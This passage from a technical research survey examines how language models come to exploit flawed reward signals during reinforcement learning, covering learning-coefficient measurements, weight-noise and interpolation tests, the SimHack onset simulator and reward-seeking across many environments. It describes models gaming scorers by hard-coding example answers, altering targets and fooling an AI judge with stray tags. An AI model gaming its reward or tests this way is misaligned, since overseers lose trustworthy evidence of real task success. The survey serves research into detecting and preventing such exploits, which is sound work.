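The LLC can keep changing while the reward stays steady. In every gridworld run, it fell gradually during the third phase, although the mouse already went straight to the cheese. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed ten runs through that phase and found an average rank correlation of −0.99 between the LLC and the training step. They attribute the fall to training gradually simplifying how the network represents a policy it has already learned.

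An exploit that appeared 500 steps ago might have a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than an honest solution that appeared 50 steps ago only because training has had longer to simplify it. The exploiting and honest solutions should therefore match in both reward and time since the reward levelled off. Estimating the LLC at three or four points along each plateau would show whether the gap persists.

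### Adapters and partial measurements

Researchers often fine-tune language models with adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. A local learning coefficient (LLC) estimated over the adapter's weights measures the breadth of a solution only across the changes the adapter can make to the network.

Estimating the LLC over only an adapter's parameters can create a difference between exploiting and honest solutions that the full network doesn't have. Suppose the regret is $w_1^2$ near an exploit and $w_2^2$ near an honest solution. Each solution has an LLC of 1/2 over both parameters. If the adapter controls only $w_1$, the exploit's LLC is still 1/2, but the honest solution's falls to 0 because changing $w_1$ doesn't affect its regret.

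The choice of weights to measure mattered in the gridworld network. The last two layers accounted for most of the LLC in the first phase, when the policy's actions didn't depend on its observations, but the convolutional layers accounted for most of it from the second phase onwards. Measuring only the last two layers would have missed most of the rise in the LLC. For a model trained through an adapter, the adapter's LLC is the relevant one for that training run, but it isn't comparable with the LLC of a model in which all the weights changed.

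### From the idealized learner to gradient training

Nobody has proved that reinforcement learning ends up where the idealized learner would. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship an open problem. For rare exploits, the two may differ a great deal, because of how the idealized learner estimates regret:

$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \dots + \rho_n g_n}{n}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the regret of the $i$-th rollout. The weight $\rho_i$ is that rollout's probability under the candidate parameters $w$, divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. A policy that would never have produced any of the rollouts so far has an estimated regret of zero. The idealized learner therefore treats untried behaviour as perfect until rollouts show otherwise, whereas GRPO doesn't directly change the probability of behaviour it hasn't sampled. The estimate becomes accurate with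 enough rollouts, but a training run may never sample a rare exploit.

In supervised learning, training can reach the solution with the higher LLC first. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. Such networks can memorize the training examples early and learn the general rule only much later. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. In the paper's analysis, the memorizing solution has the higher LLC, so the general rule is favoured in theory, but the optimizer determines when the network moves to it. A seed sweep that ended before the move would find the memorizing solution in almost every run.

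The evidence in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) is more encouraging. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly: checking whether the brackets are properly nested, and checking whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then changed the mix of examples to raise the LLC of the unwanted one. This shifted the share of retrained models that learned each algorithm. A study of exploits would need a similar experiment, because the result is a share of training runs. But the examples with the largest effects were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Giving these examples more weight also changes the gradients directly, so the LLC may not be what caused the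 shift. Wang and Murfet describe the link between the idealized learner and gradient training as a hypothesis.

### The missing comparison in language models

No published work appears to compare the LLCs of exploiting and honest language-model checkpoints. The nearest geometric study is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It found that, in mathematics training, the dominant directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs. Keeping the gradients within directions taken from a clean reference delayed the exploits. These results describe the path of training, which can turn sharply on the way to either a broad region or a narrow one, so they don't show which solution has the lower LLC.

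One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The gridworld settings use 144 million rollouts per checkpoint, about as many as 2,800 of the LeetCode training runs. The formula for $G_n$ would let an experimenter reuse one set of rollouts for every sampled network, but the probability ratios become unreliable for long answers. If noise in the weights changes the log-probability of each token by about 0.05, independently, then for answers of 1,000 tokens the effective sample size is only about 8% of the number of rollouts. If the change is 0.1, it is less than 0.01%. Elliott and colleagues suggest looking for substitutes for the regret that need less computation, such as a learned estimate of a policy's value, and leave the application to language models for later work. Their research group, Timaeus, has shared a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with GRPO on a sentiment task,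 so such measurements may follow.

The susceptibility method in the gridworld study could also help explain how training reaches an exploit. A *susceptibility* measures how much the LLC of one part of a network would change if a given starting situation became slightly more common. During the first phase, the method identified a few unusual arrangements, with the mouse against the top or left wall and the cheese right beside the corner. Removing these from training reduced the share of runs that ever learned to go straight to the cheese from 91% to 67%, whereas removing their mirror images reduced it only to 89%. An experimenter could use the same method to look for prompts that lead a policy towards an exploit, then remove them and repeat the seed sweep.

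Starting with a flawed version of the gridworld would keep compute low. The scorer could also reward the mouse for reaching the bottom-right corner, with the reward set so that walking straight there scores exactly as much as walking straight to the cheese. Both policies would then have zero regret, and the theory would predict a preference for whichever had the lower LLC. Fifty training runs with one LLC estimate each would take about 400 GPU-hours at the speeds that Elliott and colleagues report. The runs would show both which solution is broader and how often training ends in each.

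## Perturbing weights and interpolating between checkpoints

The local learning coefficient summarizes a solution's breadth in one number, but estimating it took millions of rollouts per checkpoint in the gridworld. Two other tests use the same checkpoints and require less compute. In the first, the experimenter adds random noise to the weights and records how behaviour changes. In the second, the experimenter interpolates linearly from the weights of an honest checkpoint to those of an exploiting one and checks whether proxy reward drops along the way.

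### Adding noise

The noise test needs several exploiting and several honest checkpoints, trained from the same model and with similar proxy reward.

1. Choose about seven noise levels, from one that changes almost nothing to one that breaks the model.
2. At each level, make 30 copies of every checkpoint with independent noise and sample 100 rollouts from each copy.
3. Record the exploit rate, the proxy reward, the true reward and a score on unrelated tasks.
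4. Find the noise level at which each behaviour falls to half its original rate.

With five checkpoints of each kind, this takes 210,000 rollouts, about as many as four of the LeetCode training runs.

*Beyond Autoregression* (2026) used a similar design to compare two kinds of language model, with seven noise levels, three draws of noise and 1,319 maths problems. It split the gap between the noisy models into the part that existed without noise and the part that noise added. The same split matters for exploits. If noise lowers an exploit rate from 93% to 60% and an honest model's success rate from 70% to 50%, the exploit is still more frequent, but its rate has fallen by 33 points, compared with 20 for the honest solution.

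The same amount of noise can disturb two networks by different amounts even when they compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by a second weight. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1. Noise of size 0.1 changes both weights by 10% in the first version, but in the second it changes one by 1% and the other by 100%. Scaling the noise to the typical weight in each layer removes this difference. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) scales the noise to each weight instead. It favors noise over setting activations to zero because zeroing tends to cause sudden failure rather than a gradual decline.

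Two checkpoints from the same pretrained model usually have almost identical layer scales, but one may still be more sensitive to noise overall. The experimenter can correct for this by setting each checkpoint's noise level so that both checkpoints' outputs change by the same KL divergence. This divergence should be measured on ordinary text unrelated to the task. Losing the exploit itself greatly changes the outputs on the task's own prompts, so matching the divergence on those prompts would hide part of the effect.

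### Losing the exploit or losing the model

Noise can remove an exploit by damaging the whole model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise to remove the information that made a model switch languages. In six of ten test cases, the model sometimes produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of coherent English.

An exploiting model's true reward may already be close to zero, so it can't reveal this kind of damage. The protocol therefore includes unrelated tasks.

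| Exploit rate | Proxy reward | True reward | Unrelated tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | Rises | Stable | The model has switched to honest work |
| Falls | Falls | Stays low | Stable | The model has lost the exploit without regaining the honest solution |
| Falls | Falls | Stays low | Fall | The noise has damaged the model in general |
| Stays high | Stays high | Stays low | Stable | The exploit tolerates this much noise |

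Length also affects the comparison. If noise spoils each token with a probability of 0.2%, a fake test of 10 tokens survives 98% of the time and a solution of 300 tokens only 55%. The exploit persists better here because it needs fewer correct tokens. Comparing it with honest answers of similar length would show whether anything else contributes.

### The case for sharp exploits

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits often occur at sharp maxima of the proxy reward. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in reward among 32 perturbed copies of a checkpoint. When they trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize posts, sharpness and the reward model's error both fell as the gradient shrank.

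In another experiment, a small Qwen model learned to fool an AI judge of its maths answers by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The gradient grew as the model began to do this. Penalizing large gradients raised the final accuracy from 20.7% to 41.0%, averaged over three seeds.

The growing gradient is weak evidence that the exploit was narrow. If an exploit has probability $p$ and earns $g$ more than the alternative, the gradient with respect to its log-odds is $g\,p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p=\tfrac12$, so we would expect a large gradient midway through the shift to any exploit, even one that leads to a broad region. Sharpness after the reward has levelled off would be better evidence, but Ackermann and colleagues did not compare it between exploiting and non-exploiting checkpoints with equal reward. They also warn that a flawed reward could have flat maxima, and their penalty might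 then encourage hacking.

Their measure also depends on the number of copies. If the falls in reward follow a bell curve, the largest of 32 is about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 320 about 2.9. The average fall doesn't have this problem.

The gradient penalty did less well in the mathematics environment of *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking*, the May 2026 study by Deng and colleagues. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. After two passes, it was zero with or without the penalty. A second method that favours flat regions also ended at zero. These methods only delayed the exploit, which suggests that flatness is not enough to protect against exploits.

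### From curved paths to straight lines

*Mode connectivity* concerns the path between two solutions, whereas adding noise tests the area around one. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights. Halfway along the straight line between two of them, the test error reached 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes. When they added a single bend to the path and trained its position to keep the loss low along the whole path, the error stayed almost constant. Two solutions can therefore belong to one connected low-loss region even if the error is high on the straight line between them.

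In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) investigated when error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with different random data orders and image alterations. Then they measured the error at 30 points along the line between the copies. The error rose sharply in all but the smallest network when they made the copies before any training, but it hardly rose when they made them after 3% of training for one network, or 20% for a larger one.

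For an honest checkpoint $\theta_H$ and an exploiting checkpoint $\theta_E$ from the same start, the test evaluates

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_H + \alpha\,\theta_E$$

at, say, 30 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, recording the same rates and rewards as in the noise test. A *barrier* is a drop in proxy reward along the way, but researchers measure the drop from different reference points. Frankle and colleagues compare the worst point with the mean of the two endpoints, a definition that *BUMP* (2026) restates for models with nearly equal loss. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) compares each point with a straight line drawn between the endpoint losses. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) counts only losses that are higher than at the worse endpoint. The choice matters when the endpoints earn different rewards.

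### An abrupt change without a barrier

Suppose the honest checkpoint exploits in 0.1% of rollouts and the exploiting one in 90%, and that the log-odds of exploiting change linearly along the line. They start at $\ln(0.001/0.999) = -6.91$ and end at $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Half of all rollouts exploit when the log-odds reach zero, at

$$\alpha = \frac{6.91}{6.91+2.20} \approx 0.76.$$

If every exploit earns 1 and other rollouts earn 0.8 on average, the results are:

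| Distance along the line | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 48% | 90% |
| Proxy reward | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.817 | 0.896 | 0.980 |

Most of the change in behaviour comes in the second half of the path, but the proxy reward never falls, so an abrupt change in behaviour does not prove that there is a barrier in reward. The barrier is still 0.09 when measured from the mean of the endpoints' rewards and 0.07 when measured from the line between them. Only measuring from the worse endpoint gives zero, so that definition is the best for judging whether reward would have to fall on the way to the exploit.

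If honest work also earned 1 every time, the reward would be flat. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that expected reward depends on the total share of accepted answers, not on how that share divides between correct answers and exploits.

A real barrier could arise if an exploit has parts that must match. In the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B changed the target and then wrote an expression that reached the new target. Suppose a policy chose each part independently, choosing the exploiting version with probability $p$, and only matching pairs earned the reward. The average reward would be $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which falls to 0.5 at $p=\tfrac12$. A language model can avoid this loss by making the second part fit the first, if the interpolated weights preserve that ability.

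### Barriers between fine-tuned models

A shared pretrained start makes a barrier less likely but doesn't rule one out. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of a small added output layer. Some relied on a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words, while others handled such cases much better. Straight lines between the weights of two copies in the same group generally had no barrier, but lines between copies from different groups often did. Grouping the copies by which ones connected without a barrier predicted their strategies far better than sharpness did.

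*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers that relied on a small box whose position revealed the correct answer with classifiers that used the picture itself. These are probably the closest analogue to an exploit and an honest solution. The paper found no low-loss straight line between the two kinds, even after reordering neurons to align the networks, but easily found a curved low-loss path. This suggests that a barrier on the straight line can be a sign that two solutions use different methods, but does not show that either solution is isolated.

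Both studies used supervised learning, and the BERT study added a random layer, which makes its starting points less alike than those in typical reinforcement learning. Evidence from driving simulations is more favourable to connectivity. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trained two models from the same starting point, one to favour dangerous traffic situations and the other to favour realistic ones. Interpolating between them produced a usable range of compromises. But the paper's theoretical explanation assumes a smooth reward with a single peak, which an exploitable scorer may not have.

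The quantity measured along the line can also create an apparent barrier. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp barrier between two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to imitate answers in proportion to their reward and the other trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The losses quoted along the line are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. The last is the loss of the second model itself, which had the highest accuracy on grade-school maths. The loss measured how readily a model gives the bare answer straight after the question, so it penalizes a model that works through the problem first. A test of exploits should sample and score full rollouts at each point.

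### What the direction of training reveals

Singular value decomposition splits the change in each weight matrix during a run into a sum of *rank-one* pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in a layer's input and shifts the output in one direction. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest piece of each matrix, rescaled it and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance that reinforcement learning had produced. The direction of that piece also changed almost linearly during training. Neither result held for supervised fine-tuning.

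Other work supports the linear pattern, with some qualifications. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the path through the full weight space was curved, although the size of the main component grew almost in proportion to the training step. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that straight lines fitted most individual weights fairly well in 13 settings. In one run, extending the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 improved performance up to about step 900, but performance declined beyond that.

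If a run stays near the line from its starting model to its final one, a barrier between the two is unlikely, because reward rose across the checkpoints near that line. We can't infer from this whether there is a barrier on the line from an honest solution to an exploit, and none of these studies measured exploits.

Wang and colleagues also found nearly linear changes in the log-probabilities of tokens, which gives some support to the log-odds example. They attribute the pattern to noisy rewards, which make training strengthen frequent behaviours and neglect rare ones. An exploit that starts at 0.1% is rare, so its log-odds may well change less linearly.

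Deng and colleagues found the sharper turns in hacking runs by comparing Qwen2.5-3B's main update direction at steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the similarity between the two averaged about 0.8, where 1 means no change. In a run that exploited a loophole, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The proxy reward in ordinary training had levelled off near 0.9 by about step 50, so the exploit took over between the two measurements.

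Two updates can point in different directions without a barrier between the resulting models. When Nikolich and colleagues trained a model twice with different seeds, the cosine similarity between the updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. They still found no barrier when they interpolated between the two models.

When Deng and colleagues restricted training to one direction per weight matrix, taken from a short clean run, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps, and the model kept its true reward. This suggests that the exploit needed directions that clean training didn't supply, but the study is preliminary and used a single small model. A useful follow-up would be to extrapolate a run from its steps before onset, to test whether the early direction already led to the exploit or training had to change direction to reach it.

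The rank-one result also shows a weakness of the noise test. In a model with four billion weights, random noise typically has only about 1/63,000 of its length along any given direction, so it mostly disturbs abilities that both checkpoints inherited from pretraining and largely misses the direction that training added. Shrinking the trained update towards zero tests that direction directly. When Cai and colleagues scaled the main piece of the update this way, reasoning performance peaked with that piece at about 70% of full strength. An experimenter could shrink both an exploiting update and an honest one, then compare the points at which each behaviour disappears.

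A single map can combine several of these tests. It would cover the plane through the starting model, an honest checkpoint and an exploiting checkpoint. Sampling 200 rollouts at each point of an 11-by-11 grid would take 24,200 rollouts, less than half the number in one LeetCode training run. The map would show any barriers on the three lines connecting the models, as well as simple detours around a barrier.

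### Training the exploit away and timing its return

A third test measures how easily further training can undo an exploit and bring it back:

1. Add noise to an exploiting checkpoint until it exploits less often but still does well on unrelated tasks.
2. Repair the scorer and train until the true reward matches that of an honest checkpoint. Record the number of steps.
3. Restore the flaw, continue training, and record how long the exploit takes to reach onset again.

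The noise is meant to make honest successes frequent enough for GRPO to learn from. Under the repaired scorer, a model that almost always exploits earns zero on almost every rollout, so most GRPO groups produce no update. If 0.1% of rollouts are honest successes, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with 34% if the success rate is 5%. Also running the test without noise would show how much the noise contributes to the recovery.

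To interpret how quickly the exploit returns, researchers need to compare the retrained model with one that never learned the exploit but samples it equally often when the flaw comes back. Otherwise, a quick return may only mean that the retrained model still samples the exploit more often. If the exploit returns sooner even when the sampling rates are equal, training on the repaired scorer has probably left part of the exploit in the weights.

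Khalifa and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the second step. They started from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model and tried penalties and prompt changes during reinforcement learning. All of these kept the exploit rate below 20%, but the prompt changes badly damaged honest performance, while penalties preserved it. These figures measure suppression but don't show how soon the exploit would return without the penalty.

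Results from supervised learning suggest that the second step could be slow. Lubana and colleagues found that a classifier can keep relying on the box after ordinary fine-tuning on clean images. In the BERT study, some models near the boundary between the groups moved towards the better strategy with more training, while those deep inside the shortcut group became more firmly separated from the rest.

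### Stability and arrival

An exploit's stability once training has reached it is no evidence of how likely training was to reach it. Two exploits could give identical results in all three tests even if the starting policy produces one of them a million times as often as the other.

The checkpoints are also a biased sample, because they contain only exploits that training reached. Even if all of these exploits proved robust, there might still be many fragile ones that training missed. An experimenter could look for them by fine-tuning the starting model on examples of exploits that never appeared in the seed sweep, then running the same tests on the resulting models. The honest models used for comparison should be fine-tuned on worked solutions, so that both groups learn their behaviour by the same method.

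## Applying small-model measurements to frontier training runs

Most experiments on exploits so far have used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and runs of a few hundred steps. Frontier runs cost far too much to repeat across seeds. Reinforcement learning for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model, took 10,500 GPUs four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts (Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*). That is about seven million GPU-hours, so a sweep of 30 seeds would take more than 200 million. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller runs to estimate how often frontier training reaches an exploit, but scale changes several of the quantities that determine onset.

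### More rollouts, spread over more environments

Until training changes a policy's propensity for an exploit, the expected number of times it samples the exploit is that propensity times the number of rollouts in which the exploit is possible. Lyu and colleagues' main runs had 300 steps of 256 rollouts, or 76,800 rollouts in total.

| Starting propensity | 76,800 rollouts | 100 million rollouts | 100 million rollouts, exploit possible in 1% of them |
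|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

About 93% of the small runs would never sample an exploit with a propensity of one in a million, but the large run would almost certainly sample it. A small sweep in which no run reaches onset is therefore very weak evidence about exploits this rare.

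A hundred samples may be too few for an onset, since the winning strings in Lyu and colleagues' runs were rewarded at least 234 times first. Each sample also counts for less in a large batch, because GRPO averages its update over all the rollouts in a step. Suppose the 100 million rollouts came in 10,000 steps of 10,000. The exploit would appear about once every 100 steps, and each appearance would have 1/39 of the weight it has in a batch of 256. In the three-action model, the average push per step depends on propensity and advantage but not on batch size. At the same learning rate, the large run would therefore sample the exploit 1,300 times as often as the small one but push it only about 33 times as far, because it has 33 times as many steps. This is a rough estimate, since optimizers such as Adam rescale each update. Geodesic also found in simulations that larger batches reduce the role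 of chance, so repeats of a frontier run might agree more closely than repeats of a small one.

The last column of the table matters because frontier training uses many environments, about a million for agents by Lambert's estimate. With 100 million rollouts, each environment would get about 100. An exploit that works in only one environment and has a 1% propensity there would appear about once in the whole run. A small experiment doesn't necessarily give each problem more rollouts. At its default settings, the LeetCode training in SimHack gives each of 992 problems about 50, but all the problems share one flaw, so an exploit learned on one works on the rest.

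### Starting propensity and task difficulty

A larger model may know more ways to cheat, but it may also follow the user's intentions better, so its starting propensity to exploit the reward could be higher or lower than a small model's. Gan and Isola found that weight changes that improve task performance become denser around the pretrained weights as models grow, and the same might be true for exploits. The starting propensity can mostly be measured rather than guessed, because sampling takes much less compute than training. If an exploit never appeared in three million rollouts, which is 3% of the number in a run like Beam's, its average propensity would be below one in a million, with 95% confidence.

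GRPO gives a rare exploit a smaller advantage when more of the honest attempts earn the reward. For an exploit that always works, the advantage is 3 on a problem that a small model solves 10% of the time, but only 0.33 if a large model solves the same problem 90% of the time. A small model could therefore learn an exploit that training on the same tasks would reinforce only weakly in a large model. If the company training the large model replaces solved problems with harder ones, the exploit's advantage rises again. A small-model experiment should therefore match the frontier run's success rates instead of using its problems.

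### Predicting onset in a larger model

SimHack, a simulator from Google Research, is the most complete attempt to apply measurements from a smaller model to a larger one. Deng and colleagues first recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B over 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU-hours. Most runs used the run_tests() flaw in LeetCode problems. In the other 20, the scorer ran only the example tests shown in the prompt, so a model could earn the reward by hard-coding the example answers.

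The simulator doesn't model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of three behaviours: a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. Before training, Deng and colleagues sample the starting policy to estimate these probabilities, and they express the first two as log-ratios to the third, $Z_i$. The simulator then tracks how far training has shifted them, $\Delta_{i,t}$:

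$$S_{i,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(Z_i^{\text{correct}} + \Delta_{i,t}^{\text{correct}},\; Z_i^{\text{exploit}} + \Delta_{i,t}^{\text{exploit}},\; 0\right).$$

Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw the behaviour of each rollout from $S_{i,t}$.
2. Give every rollout an advantage relative to the others on its prompt, as GRPO does.
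3. Use these advantages to calculate a multiplier $A_t$ and a shift $b_t$ for every prompt and behaviour, including prompts outside the batch.
4. Update the offsets:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t\left(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t\right).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\rho_t$ follows the recipe's learning rate. The multiplier strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, while the shift lets an exploit on one prompt make exploits on other prompts more likely. Both depend on short vectors for each combination of prompt and behaviour. Deng and colleagues fit these vectors by maximising the probability of the behaviours observed at each step of some reference runs. The full version also smooths the updates over successive steps.

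In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict when exploits would appear in half of rollouts under eight recipes with the 4B model. The recipes differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of rollouts per prompt. SimHack simulated 100 runs of each recipe, and the researchers trained ten real ones for comparison.

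| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Score for the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

### How a simulation can beat real runs

To get the second column, Deng and colleagues split the ten real runs of each recipe into two halves, used the median of one half to predict the median of the other, and averaged the error over 100 random splits. Both medians are noisy, and splitting the runs widens the gap between them, because if one half happens to contain the slow runs, the other must contain the fast ones. If they had used averages instead of medians, the average of all ten runs would differ from each half's average by exactly half the difference between the two halves. SimHack's error is also about half of the baseline's, so much of the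 11.3% may come from noise in the held-out runs. That is a good result for the simulator, but it shows only that SimHack predicted better than a sample of five real runs. A large enough sample would predict better than SimHack, because the sample's noise would shrink while any systematic error in the simulator would remain.

One of the eight targets differed from the reference runs only in model size. SimHack's error on that target was 13.8%, close to its average, so the increase from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters does not seem to have made the error unusually large.

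A company that can afford only one run may care more about the 20th percentile, the point by which the earliest fifth of runs have reached onset. The score for this percentile penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack had almost no advantage on this score and did worse than the five real runs on three of the eight recipes.

SimHack and the five real runs both have zero error on both measures for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, almost certainly because hardly any run reached onset before training ended. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset time for runs that never reach onset. A correct forecast of no onset is useful, but the zero error doesn't show whether onset would have come ten steps later or never. Without that recipe, the error in the median is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. Comparing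 survival curves would treat the runs that ended before onset more accurately.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four prompt orderings for real training runs, selecting ones predicted to delay exploits. Onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four baseline orderings, and the rate of correct answers before onset was slightly higher. One baseline ordered the problems from easy to hard and led to early onset, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

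### The distance from 4 billion parameters to a frontier model

Each vector in SimHack is specific to a prompt, so the simulator can't make predictions for prompts that weren't in the reference runs. All its tests involve one model family and two loopholes, and the eight-recipe test covers only one of the loopholes. Beam has 125 times as many parameters as the 4B model, which has about seven times as many as the 0.6B model.

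The initial sampling would also be hard to scale up. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 LeetCode problems, or about a million. Drawing the same number for each of a million environments would take a billion rollouts, ten times as many as a run like Beam's uses. An experimenter could group similar environments and sample a few from each group, but would have to assume that exploits spread the same way within a group.

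### Exploits that small models cannot carry out

Suppose an exploit takes 20 actions, and a model that attempts it gets each one right with the same independent probability. If that probability is 50%, the whole exploit succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 80% it succeeds 1.2% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. Steady improvement at individual actions can therefore let a large model routinely complete an exploit that a small model would almost never complete. The hardest exploits in djinn, EleutherAI's environment, may be like this.

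In that case, small-model experiments fail completely, because reference runs in which the exploit never succeeds contain no information about how it spreads. SimHack would start the exploit from an arbitrary small probability, because its log-ratios are undefined at zero. It also puts all exploits into one category, so if a larger model found a new exploit, SimHack would model it using data from the old one. Fitting a trend through several small models wouldn't help if all of them were below the threshold. In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia experiments, only the larger models learned an ability under every seed, which gives some reason to expect thresholds.

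Before training a large model, an experimenter can instruct it to carry out each exploit in a catalogue and see which ones it can perform. If the large model succeeds at an exploit that the small model can't perform even when instructed, the small model's sweep should not count as evidence about that exploit. This check works only for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

Training a series of increasingly large models would test the rest of the extrapolation. Before training each larger model, the experimenter would use results from the smaller ones to predict the onset of exploits, then report the errors separately for exploits that smaller models had produced and for new ones. Accurate predictions for familiar exploits would support extrapolation for those exploits, but frequent new ones would show that the predicted total reach rate is too low.

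### How variety could favour general strategies

Training on many environments could also change which exploits are reinforced most. A strategy that works in every environment can be rewarded throughout the run, unlike a trick that works in only one. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which the model considers what the scorer will reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may do honest work where the scoring is sound, but it has a reason to look for flaws in any environment.

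*Physics of RL* (2026) models this competition. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout involves reward-seeking, $r$ the average reward of such rollouts, and $s$ the average reward of the others, which rely on skills specific to the environment. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,s.$$

In a simplified version, $r$ stays fixed, reward-seeking learned in one of $D$ similar environments transfers fully to the others, and the specific skills don't transfer at all. If $p$ and $s$ are each a sigmoid of one trainable parameter, exact gradient training gives, while $p$ is small,

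$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx D\,p^2\,(r-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} \approx s^2(1-s)^2.$$

The first equation means that $1/p$ falls at the rate $D(r-s)$. Reward-seeking takes over if $1/p$ gets close to 1 before $s$ catches up with $r$. With $r = 0.5$ and $s$ starting at 0.1, the advantage $r-s$ adds up to 3.56 by the time it disappears, so the number of environments needed is about

$$D^* \approx \frac{1}{3.56\,p_0} = \frac{0.28}{p_0}.$$

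A starting rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 2,800 environments, and a rate of 1 in a million requires about 280,000. *Physics of RL* finds a similar boundary in its fuller model, nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. If these figures were realistic, a run with a million environments would be far above the boundary, and a run with one flawed environment far below it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that honest skills don't transfer between environments. But some, such as arithmetic and debugging, are useful in many environments and have nothing to do with reward-seeking. If these skills transfer even 1% as well as reward-seeking does, then reward-seeking is learned at most 100 times faster relative to them than in a single environment, however many environments there are. It could then take over only if it started in at least 0.28% of rollouts. The result would therefore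 depend much less on the variety of environments and much more on the starting rate.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on language models with several training pipelines. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The multiplication network of Li, Pandey and Chen is a small-scale example, since a wrong answer tended to disappear if it earned reward on only one problem.

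If these accounts are right, a policy could exploit an environment without having sampled that exploit before, because it learned to look for flaws in other environments. Measuring exposure to each exploit separately would then be a poor guide to whether the policy will use it. An experimenter could test this with the 26 exploit types in djinn. Each run would use the same number of rollouts, spread over 1, 5 or 20 exploit types, and end with a test on types absent from training. A higher exploit rate on those unseen types after more varied training would support the prediction.

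### Reward-seeking at several stages of one large run

Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly, since a model can act on its beliefs about the scorer without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, change those beliefs and measure the effect on behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy reads the reverse. The *grader gap* is

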